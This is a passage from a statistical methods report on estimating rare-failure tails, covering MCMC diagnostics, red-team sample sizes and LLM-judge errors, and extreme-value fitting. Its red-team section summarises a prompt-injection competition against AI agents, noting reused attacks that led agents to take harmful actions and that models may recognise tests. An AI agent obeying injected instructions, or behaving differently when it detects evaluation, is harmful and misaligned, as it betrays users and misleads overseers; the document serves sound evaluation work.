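Suppose a chain has 10,000 draws, of which ten lie above the estimated 99.9 percent quantile, and the analyst divides the chain into 100 batches of 100. If the ten fall in ten different batches, the estimated variance is close to that of independent draws. If they all fall in one batch, the estimated σ² is about ten times as large and the ESS is 1,000. That is a small sample for this quantile, because 1,000 independent draws contain on average only one value above it, and the chain entered the region only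 once. The effective number of draws beyond the quantile, ESS × (1 − α), is more informative than the ESS alone. It is still uncertain here, because a single visit gives little information about how long visits usually last.

Doss and colleagues also describe a subsampling method that needs no density estimate. It computes the quantile separately in many overlapping blocks of the chain. This method has trouble in the far tail too, because the 99.9 percent quantile of a block of 100 draws is just the largest value.

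### How long to run the chain

Raftery and Lewis proposed a rule for chain length in 1992. For independent draws, the number needed to place a quantile's level within r of its target with 95 percent probability is

N = 1.96² × α(1 − α)/r².

For the 2.5 percent quantile to within 0.005 in probability, this gives 3,746 independent draws. For the 99.9 percent quantile to within 0.0005, it gives about 15,350. The second target is fairly loose, since the estimate could fall anywhere between the true Q(667) and the true Q(2,000). A chain with τ = 20 would need about 307,000 steps to meet it.

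Raftery and Lewis adjust for dependence by treating the chain as if it switched between two states, above and below the quantile, with fixed probabilities. Doss and colleagues object that the method doesn't estimate the simulation error. Its precision is also specified in terms of the quantile's level, not in units of regret, and this matters most when the tail is sparse.

Flegal and Gong (2013), in *Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations*, prefer to run the chain until the confidence interval is narrow enough, and recommend a width of 2 percent of the quantity's standard deviation. For the mean of independent draws, a 95 percent confidence interval of that width takes about 38,000 draws. For the 99.9 percent quantile of an exponential distribution, it takes 999 times as many, or about 38 million, if the width is still 2 percent of the scores' standard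 deviation.

Their stopping rule includes a minimum run length, because an early variance estimate that happens to be too small would stop the chain too soon. This is a particular danger for regret, since the interval may be narrow only because the chain has not yet reached a region of high regret.

Guarantees for a finite chain exist, but they require a known rate of convergence. Doss and colleagues derive a guarantee for a simple chain, where 4,700 steps are enough to bring the estimated median within 0.1 of the true value with about 90 percent probability. The guarantee is cautious, since only nine of 500 trial runs of 1,000 steps each were off by more than 0.1. Few analysts with a chain over reward functions could work out its convergence rate.

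### Comparing several chains

Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains from widely spread starting points. The standard comparison is R-hat. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V an estimate of the total variance, which is approximately W plus the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √(V/W).

Chains that have settled on the same distribution give a value near 1. Splitting every chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains also reveals slow drift.

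The older version of R-hat can miss serious problems. Vehtari and colleagues ran four chains and shrank the variance of one to a third of the others', as if it had failed to explore the tails. R-hat stayed well below the usual limit at the time, 1.1, because the chains' means agreed. It also missed the problem when they shifted one of the chains for a distribution with infinite variance.

Their version of R-hat first replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to the scale of a bell curve, so that a few enormous values cannot dominate the variance. It then repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which shows whether some chains spread more widely than others. The analyst reports the larger of the two values and uses the sample only if it is below 1.01. At that limit, the standard deviation of the chains' means is about one-seventh of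 the standard deviation within a chain. They also ask for a total ESS of more than 400, because R-hat and ESS are unreliable when calculated from less information.

Even the improved R-hat has little power in the far tail. If one of four 1,000-draw chains spent ten consecutive steps in a region of very high regret and the others never entered it, those ten draws would raise R-hat by only about 0.0002. An analyst who wants the 99.9 percent quantile should list the number of draws above it in each chain, because counts of 10, 0, 0 and 0 make the difference between chains obvious.

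Tail-ESS is the smaller of the effective sample sizes (ESS) for the 5 percent and 95 percent quantiles. Software often reports it by default, and its name can suggest that it covers more of the tail than it does. It does not directly measure how well the chain estimates the 99 or 99.9 percent quantile. For those, the analyst has to compute the ESS of the corresponding indicator. If the concern is high regret, the 5 percent quantile is irrelevant, but it can still lower the reported tail-ESS.

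### An interval for the quantile

Vehtari and colleagues also give an interval that needs no density. If S is the ESS of the indicator for the α-quantile, they represent the uncertainty about the quantile's level with the distribution

Beta(Sα + 1, S(1 − α) + 1).

The 5th and 95th percentiles of this distribution are the limits of a 90 percent interval for the level. The regrets at those two levels in the sorted sample are the limits of the corresponding interval for the quantile.

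The following results are for 4,000 draws, assuming an ESS of 400 at each level:

| Quantile | Effective draws above it | 90% interval, in sample percentiles | Position from the top of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 92.8 to 96.5 | about 290th to 140th |
| 99% | 4 | 97.7 to 99.5 | about 90th to 20th |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 99.1 to 99.96 | about 40th to 2nd |

For the 99.9 percent quantile, the upper limit is the second-largest draw, and a 95 percent interval would end at the largest draw. If the regrets had the heavier tail used earlier, where P(score > x) = 1/x² and the true quantile is 31.6, a typical interval would run from about 10 to 50.

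The upper limit can still be too low, since there is a 67 percent chance that none of 400 independent draws exceeds the true 99.9 percent quantile. Vehtari and colleagues warn that the limits are unstable for extreme quantiles and suggest modelling the tail instead. Without a tail model, the analyst would need an ESS of about 3,000 to get an upper bound, the same as the number of independent draws required.

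### Why thinning adds no information

Keeping only every 20th draw makes the remaining draws look more independent but throws data away. For example, a chain of 10,000 steps has an ESS of 526 if the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further step. Keeping every 20th step leaves 500 draws with a correlation of only 0.12 between neighbours, but their ESS is 392, so they estimate the quantile less precisely than the full chain.

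If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.99, the full chain and the thinned one both have an ESS of about 50. Thinning does little harm here, but an analyst who treats the 500 remaining draws as independent overstates the evidence tenfold. The same risk applies to the 495 draws in Brown and Niekum's experiments, because keeping every 20th draw removes the correlation only if the chain moves fast enough.

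Thinning makes sense when storing or processing each draw takes a lot of memory or computation. Regret rarely requires much of either when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the chain has already solved for the best policy at each step, and the tested policy's value is its average feature counts multiplied by the weights. Brown and colleagues evaluate a policy under their whole sample with a single matrix multiplication. It is better to keep all the draws and use the ESS in the bound.

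### Regions that no chain has visited

R-hat, ESS and the beta interval are all calculated from the draws. Two target distributions that agree wherever the chains have been, but differ in a region the chains are very unlikely to enter, will produce nearly the same output, so no calculation on that output can tell them apart.

*Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (Fang, Cao and Skeel, 2017) shows how misleading an estimated effective sample size (ESS) can be. Its target distribution has two elongated peaks that form an L, with a barrier at the corner. In one run, the chain stayed in one arm for about 1,000 steps. Just before it crossed to the other, the estimated ESS for one coordinate was far above 100, which would have satisfied an analyst who wanted 100. After the crossing, the estimate fell sharply because the longer record included the much slower movement between arms.

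They propose looking for the combination of variables with the longest autocorrelation time, τ_max, because slow movement in any direction may mean the chain has barely explored some region. Estimating the probability of every possible region to within a given tolerance takes about τ_max ÷ tolerance² steps, so a tolerance of 0.0005 would require 4 million times τ_max. They call their estimates "quasi-reliable" because τ_max is also estimated from places the chain has already reached.

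Running several chains from different starting points helps most when the region a single chain missed is large. If half the plausible reward functions lie in a second region, four scattered starts will probably find it. A region with a thousandth of the probability is easy to miss, and it is enough to change the 99.9 percent quantile. The analyst can search for such a region directly by looking for reward functions under which the policy does badly, checking how well they explain the demonstrations, and starting new chains from the plausible ones. If the search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no such region exists.

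### When the posterior itself is wrong

Even a perfect sampler would give the wrong quantile if the prior or the likelihood were wrong. Brown and Niekum tested this with demonstrators who took a random action 20 percent of the time. The bounds were accurate with c between 1 and 10, but they often fell below the true regret with c = 50, which treats the demonstrator as nearly perfect.

The tail is very sensitive to c. Suppose there are two actions, and under some reward function the demonstrated one is worse by 0.1. The likelihood of that choice is 1/(1 + e^(0.1c)), which is 0.38 for c = 5 and 0.0067 for c = 50. After five such choices, the likelihood is 0.8 percent for c = 5 and about one in 74 billion for c = 50. A reward function that belongs in the tail at c = 5 therefore has negligible probability at c = 50, and no realistic chain would draw it. If the policy has high regret under that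 function, the estimated quantile will be too low, though every diagnostic may still look excellent.

Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. If a demonstrator passes through one state ten times, the formula counts the choices made there as independent evidence. Brown and Niekum found that the likelihood was sensitive to this kind of imbalance and removed repeated state-action pairs before running the chain.

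Preferences can also fail to rule out wrong reward functions. In the game Seaquest, Brown and colleagues found that the idle policy had a lower bound of 842.5 on its return, while the best of the four trained players had 25.4. The idle policy scored nothing in the actual game. None of the 12 demonstrations showed a player doing nothing, so the preferences did little to exclude reward functions that rewarded survival alone. A longer chain on the original data would only have estimated the same misleading bound more precisely. When the researchers added one idle run, ranked it below the others and repeated the sampling, the bound fell to −578.2.

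They state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the chain mixes rapidly and the preferences are accurate. ESS and R-hat help check only the second condition. An analyst can examine the others by repeating the calculation with different values of c, different priors and a few demonstrations of suspicious behaviour. If changing c from 5 to 10 moves the 99 percent quantile by more than the width of its sampling interval, running the chain for longer will not resolve the difference. Using the least favourable prior would be more cautious. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives bounds of that kind, but for the regret a learning algorithm accumulates during training, not the regret of a fixed policy.

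## How much a set of red-team runs says about the tail of harm

Related red-team attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so an analyst needs their effective sample size (ESS), as with an MCMC chain. To calculate it, the analyst must first work out which attempts are related. The ESS cannot correct for attackers who learn as they go or for judges who make mistakes.

### Where the dependence comes from

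Red-team attempts are often correlated. A model that refuses one phrasing of a request will usually refuse the others, and a model that complies with one will often comply with several. Later turns in a conversation share the context of earlier ones. Testers of agents sometimes save a long run at a promising point and replay it many times from there, so all the resulting runs share the same beginning. People and attack programs reuse the same methods. If a single judge scores every attempt and misreads one kind of answer, it will repeat the error wherever that kind of answer appears.

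The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* shows how concentrated attacks can be. About 50 of the 464 participants accounted for 88 percent of the activity. When the organisers searched the successful attacks for near-copies, they found one set of 63, all submitted by the same person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

### The design effect

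Score each attempt 1 if it produced a failure and 0 if it did not. Let p be the failure probability and ρ the correlation between two of these indicators in the same group. The number of failures in a group of m attempts has variance

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term adds up the variances of the individual attempts, and the second adds the covariances between them. If the groups are independent of one another, the variance of the overall failure rate grows by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the ESS.

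Suppose a team makes 2,000 attempts, with 20 variants of each of 100 requests, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the attempts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. Writing 1,000 variants of each request would raise the total to 100,000 attempts but the ESS only to just under 200, because each request can contribute the equivalent of at most 1/ρ = 2 independent attempts. Spreading the original 2,000 attempts over 200 requests would raise the ESS to 364.

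Published correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258, which reduced 2,400 answers to an ESS of 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the correlation averaged 0.90. This reduced the ESS to about 130 and widened the margin of error on an accuracy of 75 percent from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

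A report has to state its unit of counting before anyone can apply this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users would experience, is therefore unknown.

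*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that when groups differ greatly in size, m should be the size-weighted mean, Σm²/Σm, because large groups contain many more pairs. The average participant in the competition held 585 chats, but if 50 people held 88 percent of all chats, the size-weighted mean is at least 4,200. Even a correlation of 0.01 between chats by the same person would then give a design effect of about 43 and reduce 271,588 chats to an ESS of about 6,300. The 95 percent margin on the overall success rate of 3.18 percent would grow from ±0.07 to ±0.43 percentage points.

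The organisers' own intervals are much narrower. For agents that use tools, they report a success rate of 4.68 to 4.96 percent, and an interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. The adjusted figures above are only a rough guide, since Noonan's formula assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its failure rate. That may not hold here, because attackers who succeed have a reason to continue.

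### Correlation between failures, not scores

As with a chain, ρ here is the correlation between exceedances of the chosen threshold, which can be quite different from the correlation between scores. Noonan gives an example with pairs of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In half the pairs, the two scores are equal, and in the other half, the second is 1 minus the first. The correlation between scores is zero because the two halves cancel out. But both scores exceed 0.9 in 5 percent of pairs, compared with 1 percent if they were independent, so the correlation between exceedances is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.44. An analyst who used the score correlation would miss a 44 percent increase in variance.

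Noonan also found a difference between two correlations in a model's scores on 11,873 reading-comprehension questions. For questions about the same paragraph, the correlation between scores was −0.003, but the correlation between whether each score exceeded the 90 percent quantile was 0.064.

If one attempt in a group fails, another fails with probability p + (1 − p)ρ, which is close to ρ when failures are rare. With a ρ of 0.5, once one version of a request has produced a failure, another will do so about half the time. The competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Attacks overall succeeded far less often on those models, which suggests a ρ of about 0.5 or more for exact repeats of an attack.

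The correlation between exceedances also changes with the threshold. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.32 at the 90th percentile and 0.18 at the 99th, and it approaches zero as the threshold rises further. If a single flaw can make many variants fail badly, the correlation between exceedances stays positive however high the threshold is. Moderate scores are not reliable evidence of which case applies.

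The tail is hard to measure even when observations are less correlated there. In Noonan's bell-curve example of 200 observations in groups of four, the effective sample size rises from 102 at the 90 percent quantile to 130 at the 99 percent quantile, but the effective number of observations above the quantile falls from about ten to 1.3.

### Error bars when few groups contain a failure

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. The method needs no separate estimate of ρ. For failure indicators, it is very nearly

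standard error = √[Σ (failures in the group − failures expected in the group)²] ÷ M,

where the sum runs over the groups, M is the number of attempts, and the expected number is the group's size times the overall failure rate. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now offers the calculation as a standard option.

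Suppose the team with 100 requests sees ten failures in its 2,000 attempts, a rate of 0.5 percent. If the failures come from ten different requests, the clustered standard error is 0.15 percentage points, about the same as for independent attempts. If they all come from one request, it is 0.50 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 percent. A failure rate can't be negative, so the bell-curve approximation behind the interval is unreliable here. If the team sees no failures, the standard error is zero, and the interval wrongly implies certainty that the failure rate is zero.

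Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 independent questions, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. In small samples of grouped questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true value too rarely.

Another method is to bootstrap whole groups by drawing 100 requests with replacement and keeping all 20 variants of each. If all ten failures came from one request, 37 percent of the resamples omit that request and show no failures. The 95 percent interval then runs from 0 to 1.5 percent, and its upper end is the failure rate when that request is drawn three times. If the test had no failures, no resample will have any.

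For a clean test, the analyst can fall back on counting. A request is at least as likely to produce a failure somewhere in its 20 variants as in any one of them. The zero-failure bound for 100 independent requests, 3 percent, is therefore also a valid bound on the failure rate per attempt. A tighter bound requires an assumption about how failures cluster:

| Assumption about the 20 variants of a request | 95% upper bound after 2,000 clean attempts |
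|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.15% |
| Each request has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with ρ = 0.5 | 0.83% |
| A few requests fail half the time and the rest never do (ρ close to 0.5) | 1.5% |
| No assumption | 3.0% |

The second row uses a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends over putting the ESS into the formula for independent trials. That formula gives 3/190, or 1.6 percent, which is close to the third row's bound but nearly twice the second's, even though both rows have about the same ρ. The second row's bound is lower because the beta distribution spreads failures over more requests, so a test is more likely to catch one. The same ESS can therefore correspond to quite different bounds.

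Bowyer and colleagues also use a beta-binomial model, with prior distributions for the overall rate and for how much groups differ. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. However, in their main simulation they drew the true rates from the model's own priors, which favoured the model, and few of those rates were close to zero.

Hierarchical models extend this idea to several levels, such as attempts within requests within categories of harm. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations, including those with 20 or fewer results. Each category has its own failure rate, and the model assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. This pulls each category's estimate towards the others, especially where data are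 scarce. A category with no failures in 20 attempts gets an estimate above zero, and one with a single failure in 20 usually gets an estimate below 5 percent.

Pooling also keeps the largest category from dominating the estimate. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47 percent right on 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is 78 percent, while the hierarchical estimate is halfway between the two category scores. Which estimate is better depends on the mix of tasks in deployment, which neither reflects.

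If only one or two groups contain a failure, there is little data on how much groups differ, so the prior largely determines the answer. In the same example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the overall mean that puts 95 percent of its probability on accuracies between 12 and 88 percent. That is reasonable for a benchmark but not for rare failures. After 2,000 independent clean attempts, this prior would give a most likely failure rate of about 0.3 percent, twice the upper bound from counting. An analyst of rare harm needs a prior that allows for very low rates, and should report how much the result changes under a different prior.

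### Attackers who learn as they go

The methods above treat the attempts, even if correlated, as a sample from a fixed source. An attacker who builds each attempt on the last is trying to find the maximum, so the source changes during the search. Suppose someone fails 200 times and then finds an attack that always works. Their success rate is 0.5 percent if they stop at once, 20 percent if they use the attack 50 times, and 83 percent if they use it 1,000 times, even though the model and the discovery are the same in each case.

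Effective sample size (ESS) measures only how precisely a sample estimates the average of the distribution it was drawn from, so it cannot be used to convert the success rate of a red-team search into the frequency of failure in ordinary use.

In the competition, successful attacks on several models began to accumulate faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, and the organisers suggest that participants had found effective strategies and reused them. The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Success rates in the replay ranged from 2.5 to 53 percent, compared with 0.5 to 8.5 percent in the competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier had higher rates than Gemini in the replay. The organisers warn against treating the competition rates as measures of security in deployment, partly because attackers could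 see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

The number of tries matters as much as the choice of attacks. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. When the organisers used a selected set of those attacks, ten queries per behaviour brought the success rate close to 100 percent for most models.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. For each request, the first method could choose from 392 responses, while the second had only one. If each response has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98 percent, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

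Kaur's solution is to count each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answers, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the next one's chance of success is 26 percent, however many prompts the ten contained.

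A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign is much more likely to succeed against an unsafe one. Suppose it would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. Failure is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. It would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark, all without a model failure, to favour a model failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 as strongly. But if the campaign would also succeed 85 percent of the time against the acceptable model, its failure favours that model by a factor of only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, and the results may not carry over to a model that recognises the test.

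Teams that want a failure rate can measure it after they finish searching for attacks. They can keep the attack they found unchanged, apply it to a fresh random sample of requests, and count the failures. This gives a valid estimate of how often the attack causes failures on such requests, but not of how often real users will think of it.

### Judge errors at low failure rates

Developers often use a language model to judge responses, because people cannot read millions of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that such a judge will report on average:

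judged rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the sensitivity is 90 percent, and the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. In a million responses, 100 are failures. The judge flags 90 of them and about 1,000 harmless responses, or about 11 false alarms for every real failure it catches. The judged failure rate is 0.109 percent, and it would still be 0.1 percent if the model never failed. An analyst who fitted a tail to the flagged cases would mostly be studying the judge's mistakes.

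*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that reverses the formula:

estimated p = (judged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With the exact error rates, this recovers 1 in 10,000. But if the analyst estimated the false-positive rate as 0.9 in 1,000, the result would double, and at 1.1 in 1,000 it would be slightly negative. People would have to label about 2.5 million harmless responses to reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate to a fifth of the true failure rate. Small calibration sets are useful for common behaviours but not for one this rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but even a set several hundred times larger would be far too small here.

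Having people review every flagged response takes much less work. In the example, they would read about 1,090 responses and remove most of the false alarms, though a reviewer who wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alarms would add ten false failures to the 90 real ones. The review would not find the ten failures that the judge missed. A random check of 3,000 unflagged responses would probably find none of them either, and the resulting upper bound of 0.1 percent would allow for about 1,000 missed failures. Testing the judge on known failures gives an estimate of its sensitivity, but those failures may be more obvious than the ones it misses.

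Asking the same model to judge again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings from the same model for each item in the VerifyBench test. The ratings were so strongly correlated (ρ between 0.50 and 0.93) that ten carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A second judge helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first.

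Judges can also distort comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured failure rates are nonetheless 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes more missed-failure errors than false alarms on the first system and the reverse on the second. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

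Some harms leave a trace that a program can check, such as a deleted file or a sent payment. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in 32 of those a language model also judged the agent's final response. Such a program can have a very low false-positive rate, but it cannot determine whether written advice is dangerous.

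## Fitting a tail model above a high threshold

Bounding Q(n) by counting takes about 3n independent cases. An analyst with fewer can use peaks over threshold (POT), choosing a high score u, fitting a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed it, and extending the curve to rarer scores. The usual curve is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), because most tails approach one as u rises, by a theorem from the 1970s.

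### The theorem and its limits

August Balkema and Laurens de Haan published the theorem in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975. By the theorem, if the largest of many independent scores has a stable distribution after rescaling, the distribution of the excesses over a threshold approaches a GPD as the threshold rises.

In symbols, let F(x) be the probability that a score X is at most x, and let x* be the highest possible score, which may be infinite. The condition is that some numbers aₘ > 0 and bₘ exist for which

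F(aₘx + bₘ)^m → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)) as m grows,

with exp(−e^(−x)) on the right if ξ = 0. The left side is the probability that the largest of m independent scores is at most aₘx + bₘ. When the condition holds, the distribution of the excesses, Fᵤ(y) = P(X − u ≤ y | X > u), satisfies

largest gap between Fᵤ(y) and G(y) over all y → 0 as u → x*,

where G is a GPD with the same ξ and a scale σ that depends on u:

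G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or 1 − e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

Most continuous textbook distributions meet the condition. The Poisson and geometric distributions do not, so scores that count events, such as the number of errors in a run, need extra care.

The theorem describes what happens as u approaches the highest possible score, so it doesn't establish how close the match is at a threshold low enough to leave sufficient data for fitting. It also limits only the absolute gap between two probabilities, which is a weak guarantee for rare events. If 5 percent of cases exceed u, a 1-in-10,000 case has a probability of 0.002 among the exceedances. A gap of 0.001 would be invisible on a graph of the two curves, but it is half of that probability.

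Convergence can be slow, even for the normal distribution. Its limiting shape is ξ = 0, but a GPD matched to it just above the 95 percent quantile has ξ ≈ −0.20 and a maximum of 4.04 standard deviations, although one in 37,000 draws from the normal distribution exceeds that value. The same GPD gives a Q(100,000) of 3.6, but the true value is 4.3.

A rare kind of failure can also dominate the tail beyond the observed data, as the trap-filled layouts may in Schwarzer and Niekum's grid task. The theorem may still hold for the mixture of layouts, but only above thresholds too high for a small test to reach.

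### From a threshold to a quantile

The scale σ has the same units as the score and sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ has no units and determines how quickly large excesses become rare. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose u, and record the number of exceedances k and their share of the sample, ζ.
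2. Estimate σ and ξ from the excesses y₁ to yₖ. Maximum likelihood picks the values under which the observed excesses are most probable, by maximising −k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).
3. Multiply ζ by the GPD's tail probability to get P(X > x) = ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to the target probability p and solving for x gives the quantile.

quantile = u + (σ/ξ)[(ζ/p)^ξ − 1], or u + σ ln(ζ/p) when ξ = 0.

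The formula applies only when p is below ζ. When ξ = 0, the quantile rises linearly with the logarithm of n, and some forecasts of deployment risk rely on this relationship.

The sign of ξ matters a great deal. The last column below is for the target Q(10,000), with σ = 1 and 5 percent of cases exceeding u.

| Shape | Kind of tail | Familiar example | Height of Q(10,000) above u |
|---|---|---|---|
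| ξ = −1 | ends at u − σ/ξ | uniform distribution | 1.0 |
| ξ = 0 | exponential | exponential distribution; the bell curve in the limit | 6.2 |
| ξ = 0.5 | power law | Student's t with two degrees of freedom | 42.7 |

Many scores for AI systems have an upper limit. An elicitation probability cannot exceed 1, and regret has a maximum when the rewards and the time horizon are bounded. For such scores, the true shape parameter ξ is normally negative. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) makes this point about the errors of neural networks, reports that the usual estimators of ξ often fail to give a negative value, and derives a new estimator for the negative case. If the estimate of ξ is positive for a bounded score, extrapolating far enough will give impossible values, so the analyst should compare every extrapolated quantile with the known limit.

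### An example with 100 exceedances

Suppose a team scores 2,000 independent runs and sets u at the 95 percent quantile, which leaves 100 exceedances. Maximum likelihood gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. For the 1-in-10,000 quantile, ζ/p is 0.05/0.0001 = 500, and the estimate is

(1/0.2)(500^0.2 − 1) = 12.3 units above u.

For ξ above −1/2 and a large number of exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.12 here. The 95 percent interval for ξ therefore runs from −0.035 to 0.435. This includes both negative and positive values, so we cannot tell from the data whether the score has an upper limit. If σ stays at 1, the quantile is 5.6 units above u at the low end of the interval and 32 units above u at the high end.

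Holding σ fixed is artificial, because the team estimated both parameters from the same excesses. The standard error of σ is σ√(2(1 + ξ)/k), or 0.15, and the correlation between the two estimates is −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), or −0.65. A sample that gives a high estimate of ξ therefore tends to give a low estimate of σ, and the two errors partly cancel in the quantile. The estimate of σ averages about 0.80 when the estimate of ξ is 0.435, and about 1.20 when it is −0.035. With those values, the range for the quantile narrows to between 6.7 and 26 units.

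The delta method, a common shortcut, combines the two standard errors and their correlation into a single standard error for the quantile. Here that standard error is 4.5, which gives a symmetric interval from 3.4 to 21 units. The lower limit is too low to be believable for a score that one run in 10,000 exceeds, because under the fitted GPD about seven of the 100 exceedances lie more than 3.4 units above u.

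A profile-likelihood interval avoids this mistake. For each possible value of the quantile, the analyst finds the best-fitting pair of σ and ξ that produces it, and keeps the value if that pair's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. For excesses that closely follow the fitted GPD, the interval runs from roughly 7 to 35 units. It extends 5 units below the estimate and more than 20 above it, because the observed scores rule out a low quantile but provide little evidence against a much heavier tail.

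| Method | 95% interval, in units above u |
|---|---|
| Change ξ, keep σ = 1 | 5.6 to 32 |
| Change ξ, let σ change with it | 6.7 to 26 |
| Delta method | 3.4 to 21 |
| Profile likelihood | about 7 to 35 |

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) ran a pilot of this size on a language model, with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances. The interval for ξ was even wider, from 0.24 to 1.00. If the exceedances are clustered, 100 of them contain less information than these formulas assume, so the interval must be wider still.

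Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, compared such intervals on simulated data whose true tail they knew. They drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 heavy-tailed scores, fitted a GPD above the 95 percent quantile, and measured how often new cases exceeded the resulting bound. The plain GPD quantile was too low when samples were small and targets extreme. The upper end of the profile-likelihood interval was the most cautious bound and nearly always met its target. Bootstrap and delta-method bounds fell slightly short for the rarest events. The profile method's main weakness was that the software sometimes failed to find the upper limit. This happened in 85 percent of trials for the rarest target and the smallest samples, which had 50 exceedances, though a slightly different threshold often solved the problem.

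A plain estimate gives too little protection partly because a bound that is too low adds more missed cases than a bound that is too high by the same amount removes. If the GPD in the example is correct, 5.5 cases per 10,000 exceed a bound set 5 units too low, and 0.3 exceed a bound set 5 units too high. The average is 2.9 per 10,000, almost three times the intended rate, even though the two errors in the bound average to zero.

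Pasche and colleagues also tested their bounds on later data, which few studies of extremes do. They calibrated bounds on the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern with ten years of records and checked them against the next 38. For every forecasting model they tried, the flow exceeded the bounds no more often than intended. But at the strictest level, 99.99 percent, only 1.4 exceedances were expected over the whole test, so it could hardly distinguish a correct bound from one that is exceeded twice as often.

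### Other estimators

Maximum likelihood works well with many exceedances but can be unreliable with few. When the shape parameter ξ is below −1, the likelihood has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the fitted endpoint approaches the largest score. In *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) used several R packages to fit 1,000 simulated samples with about 20 exceedances each. Some packages could return shape estimates below −1, and two returned exactly zero suspiciously often. A small sample is therefore worth fitting with more than one package.

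Probability-weighted moments replace the likelihood with two averages. Let A be the mean excess, and let B be the mean of each excess multiplied by the estimated probability of a larger one. Then

ξ = 2 − A/(A − 2B) and σ = 2AB/(A − 2B).

The calculation needs no numerical search, and Belzile and colleagues note that such estimators may be more robust in small samples. But these estimators require ξ below 1 and can give an upper limit lower than a score already in the data.

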